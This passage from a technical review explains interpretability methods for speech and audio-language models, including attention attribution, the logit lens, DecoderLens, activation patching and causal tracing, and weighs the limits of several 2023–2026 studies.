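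The emotion classifier uses an attention layer to combine the frames of a recording, and the layer's weights can serve as attribution scores. The frames come in two parts, so there are two sets of scores, one for the words and one for the voice. The scores could show, for instance, that the classifier relied on the word "fine" at one moment and on a trembling voice at another.

Mohebbi and colleagues compared these scores with Integrated Gradients for a classifier trained on Wav2Vec2's original activations. They marked the peaks and valleys of loudness and pitch in each recording, and the words with a positive or negative meaning, then measured how much of the score fell on them. The acoustic weights matched the changes in loudness and pitch, and the textual weights matched the emotional words, both better than Integrated Gradients did. The textual weights also matched the changes in loudness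 and pitch fairly well, since people tend to stress emotional words.

The researchers call this a preliminary investigation. It shows that the scores fall where a person would expect, but not what the classifier relied on. Each frame's activations contain information from other frames, so a high weight on one moment may reflect a sound from another. They also didn't check whether retrained encoders would give the same scores, a check later made for the standard methods in the 2025 reliability study.

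The method also can't explain an existing classifier, because it builds a new one on top of the speech model and explains that. So it is better suited to finding out which information in a speech model's activations is useful for a task than to auditing a particular decision.

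## Reading and altering the intermediate layers of speech models

Probes and bottleneck encoders are extra networks, and their results may partly reflect how they were trained. The logit lens, introduced in 2020, avoids this by using a text model's own output layer to turn an earlier layer's activations into words.

### The logit lens

A language model predicts the next token by comparing the activations in its last layer with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens makes the same comparison with the activations h from an earlier layer:

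P(token) = softmax(W · norm(h))

W contains the token vectors, norm is the scaling step that normally follows the last layer, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In an invented example, the vocabulary has only two tokens, "the" with the vector (0, 1) and "Paris" with (1, 0). The model reads "The capital of France is", and a middle layer has the activations (1, 2). If we ignore the scaling, "the" scores 2 and "Paris" scores 1, so the lens gives "the" a probability of 73%. The last layer has the activations (3, 1), which give "Paris" 88%, so the model's prediction changed between the two layers.

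This can work because the residual connections help the numbers keep their meaning from layer to layer, though they don't always keep it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens gives no plausible predictions for some text models, such as BLOOM and GPT Neo. It also describes representational drift, in which different layers represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens reduces this drift problem by training a small correction for each layer. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that even when the lens works, later layers may overwrite the top token, and the model may rely on information that never appears as a top token.

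A speech encoder usually has no output layer for words. Whisper's encoder passes its activations to the decoder through cross-attention, with no residual connection between the two. Before fine-tuning, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT have no vocabulary of words or letters.

### DecoderLens

Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, solved this problem for Whisper by using the entire decoder as the lens. Mohebbi was the only one of the five from Tilburg. Gabriele Sarti worked in Groningen, and Anna Langedijk, Willem Zuidema and Jaap Jumelet in Amsterdam. Their method gives the decoder an intermediate encoder layer i in place of the last layer n:

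normal output = decoder(norm(encoder layer n))

DecoderLens output = decoder(norm(encoder layer i))

The decoder then writes a whole sentence as usual, and nothing needs training.

They tested three sizes of Whisper on 100 recordings in each of nine languages. One English speaker talked about saving energy by turning off gadgets that are "not in use". The medium version of Whisper produced the following:

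- Layers 1 to 7 gave no text.
- Layers 8 to 11 gave a few unrelated words, such as "tornado".
- Layers 12 to 14 gave unrelated sentences, some of them repetitive.
- Layers 15 to 19 gave the right sentence, but with "not news" instead of "not in use".
- Layer 20 gave "not used", and layers 21 to 24 were correct.

"Not news" sounds much like "not in use", so the decoder had apparently received roughly the right sounds by layer 15. Most recordings in all nine languages showed a similar pattern. The word error rate fell in earlier layers for transcription than for translation into English.

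The researchers also applied DecoderLens to text models, including a small transformer trained to find values that make a logical formula true. Given a formula that requires exactly one of "not a" and "not d" to be true, layer 3 made both a and d false. This satisfies each "not" separately but makes the whole formula false, and layer 4 corrected the error. In Flan-T5, some middle layers named more capital cities correctly than the last layer, provided the prompts used normal capitalisation.

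The main reason to doubt the method is that the decoder learned to read only the last layer. As Langedijk and colleagues acknowledge, blank output from layers 1 to 7 may mean that the decoder can't read those layers, even if they contain information about the words. Some of the output also comes from the decoder itself. In the logic model, it wrote variables and values in the correct format even when given random noise. A correct transcript is therefore much stronger evidence about what a layer contains than a wrong or missing one, because a decoder can hardly guess "gadgets" without information from the recording.

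### The same encoder with another decoder

The later studies of lenses and interventions discussed here come from other groups. In August 2025, researchers at aiOla published *Beyond Transcription*, which applies the same operation, under the name Encoder Lens, to the large version of Whisper, which has 32 encoder layers. They used 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. Most layers up to layer 22 produced nothing or only punctuation, and only the last two reliably produced correct transcripts.

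In between, the output was sometimes fluent but wrong. One speaker began "Yes, I need repose", and layer 26 produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." From layer 27 on, the output often got stuck repeating a phrase.

The researchers also tested Qwen2-Audio, which they describe as combining an unchanged copy of Whisper's encoder with a large language model. The last five layers gave accurate transcripts. Earlier layers mostly produced stock phrases, and "Kids are talking by the door" appeared at least once for 390 of the 400 recordings, probably because the model had memorised it from its training data. If the two encoders are identical, the same activations produced different text with different decoders. A lens therefore measures how well a particular decoder can read a layer, rather than exactly what the layer contains.

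In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied two English speech recognisers from NVIDIA. One of them uses a single linear output layer to assign a piece of text or a blank to each frame, so that layer can be applied directly to earlier activations, as with the logit lens. Applied to the last of the 18 encoder layers, it gave a word error rate of about 8% on clean recordings. Applied to any earlier layer, it gave garbled text with error rates above 100%, which is possible because extra words count as errors. Yet a probe could identify letters with 81% accuracy two layers before the end. The letter labels came from the model's own final output, but the result still shows that the activations contained a lot of information that the output layer couldn't decode.

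Sayed and colleagues also removed one layer at a time. Removing a middle layer did little harm, while removing the last one ruined nearly every transcript in this model. They argue that this method avoids the objection to lenses, because the output layer still receives activations in the format it was trained on. That isn't true when the last layer is removed, because the output layer then receives the activations of the layer below, exactly as with the lens. Removing the second-to-last layer is a better test. It raised the share of transcripts that diverged almost completely from the correct text by 26 to 50 percentage points, so the last two layers seem to matter more than the middle ones.

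### Speech that turns into text

The logit lens works without a separate decoder on language models that take speech as part of their input, because these models have a vocabulary. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026), a study from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, applies the logit lens to models whose vocabulary contains both text tokens and speech tokens, which are codes for short stretches of sound. The models learn to predict the next token in sentences that switch between speech and text, without being trained to transcribe.

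The researchers played the models spoken sentences. In roughly the first two layers of a model based on Llama 3.2, the lens gave mostly speech tokens. From there to about layer 25 it gave mostly text, and in the last few layers it returned to speech. Earlier research had found a similar pattern in multilingual text models, whose middle layers favour English.

One spoken word covers several speech tokens, so Sternberg and colleagues had to adapt the lens to check whether the text matched the speech. They aligned the words with the audio and counted a word as found if it was among the ten most likely tokens at any of its positions in any layer. On 282 synthetic prompts such as "The capital of France is", the lens found 62% of the spoken words, 24% of the words that came next and 42% of the answers. On natural recordings, it found 72% of the spoken words. Checking many positions and layers makes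 chance matches more likely, but other words of similar frequency were found much less often.

The intermediate text sometimes developed along with the sound. "Kingdom" first appeared as "king", and "lime" appeared as "line".

The researchers then trained several versions of the Llama model. The table shows how many spoken words the lens found.

| Starting point | Training data | Words found |
|---|---|---|
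| Text model | Speech, text and one third mixed sentences | 48.8% |
| Text model | Speech, text and two thirds mixed sentences | 49.1% |
| Text model | Speech, text and five sixths mixed sentences | 2.7% |
| Text model | Speech and text, never mixed | 3.8% |
| Text model | Speech only | 0.2% |
| Random weights | Speech and text, never mixed | 5.8% |
| Random weights | Speech, text and one third mixed sentences | 2.2% |

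The models needed both to start as text models and to train on mixed sentences. The collapse at five sixths is harder to explain, but Sternberg and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little pure speech and pure text.

Across the models the researchers compared, the share of spoken words found had a rank correlation of 0.70 with accuracy on simple factual questions. A model that starts out as a text model has already learned more facts and is also more likely to turn speech into text. The correlation therefore doesn't show that latent transcription helps a model recall facts, and the researchers make no causal claim.

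Other models insert continuous audio vectors into a language model instead of speech tokens. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, applied the lens to one of these, Qwen3-Omni, at the audio positions. The model received a clip and a question with four possible answers. An answer might rank high just because it is a common word, so the researchers kept the text the same and changed only the sound. In the middle layers, the right answer ranked first among the four in 40% of cases with the real clip, 32% with another clip of the same kind and 22% with silence, after correcting for an uneven choice of answers. Relevant words appeared at only 4 to 30% of the audio positions. Averaging over positions would have hidden most of the effect, so Fan and colleagues used the best position for each answer.

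Some speech models also anticipate what a person is about to say. In one example from *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026), the user had only reached "pros and" when intermediate layers gave "cons".

### Activation patching

Lenses, like probes, show what information is available but not whether the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether it does. A researcher saves the model's activations on one input, then inserts some of them while the model processes a different input. If the output moves towards the one for the first input, the inserted activations affect the result. Like the interventions on "cleam pan", patching changes the network itself.

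*Beyond Transcription* used patching to study 102 recordings that make Whisper repeat a phrase over and over. The researchers replaced the output of one decoder component at a time with its output for a clean recording. Replacing the cross-attention output in decoder layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and doing so in layer 18 stopped it in another 13%. Replacing the output of a single attention head in layer 18, one of 640 in the decoder, stopped it in 78% of cases. Replacing self-attention or feed-forward outputs had no measurable effect. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers seem to have picked the best components using the same recordings.

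In the experiment with "white lice" and "white rice", the inserted activations came from white noise and contained no information about either word. This version of patching can therefore show what happens when a component's normal contribution is removed, but not that the component carries the right answer.

### Recalling facts from speech

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching with three runs. The first uses the normal input. The second uses a damaged input, so the model usually gets the answer wrong. The third also uses the damaged input, but the researcher restores some activations from the first run. The indirect effect is the probability of the right answer in the third run minus its probability in the second.

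In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used this method to find where text models retrieve facts. They added noise to the tokens for the subject of a sentence, such as "Italy" in "The capital of Italy is", and restored one part of the network at a time. Restoring parts at the subject had strong effects, especially in the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, and restoring parts at the last token had further effects in higher layers.

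*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Gothenburg and Stockholm, repeated this with SpiritLM, a version of the text model Llama 2 trained further on a mixture of text and speech tokens. The researchers had a synthetic voice read the prompts aloud. They used forced alignment to find the subject in the audio so that they could add noise to it, then grouped the results for the speech tokens by word.

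With written prompts, SpiritLM behaved almost exactly like Llama 2, so the earlier result held. With spoken prompts, the effect was much smaller and more spread out, though some of it remained around the subject. Modica and colleagues conclude that the mechanism only partly carries over to speech. They can't say whether this is due to the model, the noise or the mapping between speech tokens and words.

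The measure itself may account for some of the difference. A spoken name covers many more tokens than a written one, so restoring a single token brings back less of it. The indirect effect also depends on how confident the model was to begin with. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 from text but only 0.2 from speech, the effect can't normally exceed 0.2 for speech, even if restoring the activations fully recovers the original probability.

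Sternberg and colleagues' findings suggest another explanation. If a model has to turn speech into text before it can look up a fact, the lookup may happen at different layers and positions depending on the word. Averaging over hundreds of prompts would then spread the effect out. Neither study tested this.

### Where the sound reaches the answer

Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, a study from National Taiwan University and Carnegie Mellon University published in March 2026, used a score that allows for differences in confidence:

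recovery rate = (P_patched − P_damaged) / (P_clean − P_damaged)

If the right answer has a probability of 0.9 with the real recording, 0.3 with the damaged one and 0.75 after patching, the recovery rate is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

The models had to recognise an animal, an emotion, a speaker's gender or a language. These properties have no single subject word to damage, so the researchers replaced the entire recording with silence of the same length. They then restored the activations at all text positions in one layer. This shows how much of the relevant information had moved from the audio positions to the text positions by that layer.

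In two DeSTA models, the recovery rate rose gradually and levelled off after about layer 15. In two Qwen models it stayed near zero until the last third of the network, while in Voxtral it rose early. Some rise is inevitable, because the text positions start with no information about the sound and the model produces its answer from the last of them. The experiment also shows at what depth the information reaches these positions.

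The same caution applies to patching one position at a time. The last token before the answer had the largest effect in all the models. Chen and colleagues call this a bottleneck, and others have found the same in models that process images. But in the final layer, restoring this token has to restore the answer. The smaller effects at the answer options, such as "male" and "female", are more informative. In some tasks these appeared in the middle layers, which suggests that the models had already begun to combine the options with the sound.

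Fan and colleagues patched the audio positions of Qwen3-Omni, using ten clips that the model answered correctly only when it received the sound. Restoring these positions in the early layers brought back all ten answers, and restoring them in the middle layers brought back nine. Restoring them in the last fifth of the layers brought back none, because by then the answer no longer depended on the audio positions. Restoring the text positions in the middle layers also brought back nine answers. This is compatible with the late rise in the older Qwen models, because the "middle" patch covered 22 layers and extended to 80% of the network's depth.

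Patching many positions at once can also be misleading. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studied how audio-language models use prosody. Patching the answer position in a late layer shifted the output in the expected direction, while patching it in layer 1 had almost no effect. Patching every position in the late layer sometimes shifted the output in the opposite direction.

Chen and colleagues describe silence as a neutral replacement, but the classifiers that García-Peguinho and colleagues tested responded to it as a kind of sound. Silence may also have affected which recordings remained in the experiment, because Chen and colleagues left out recordings that the model got right even without the sound. If a model answers "male" whenever it receives silence, only recordings of women are left in the gender task.
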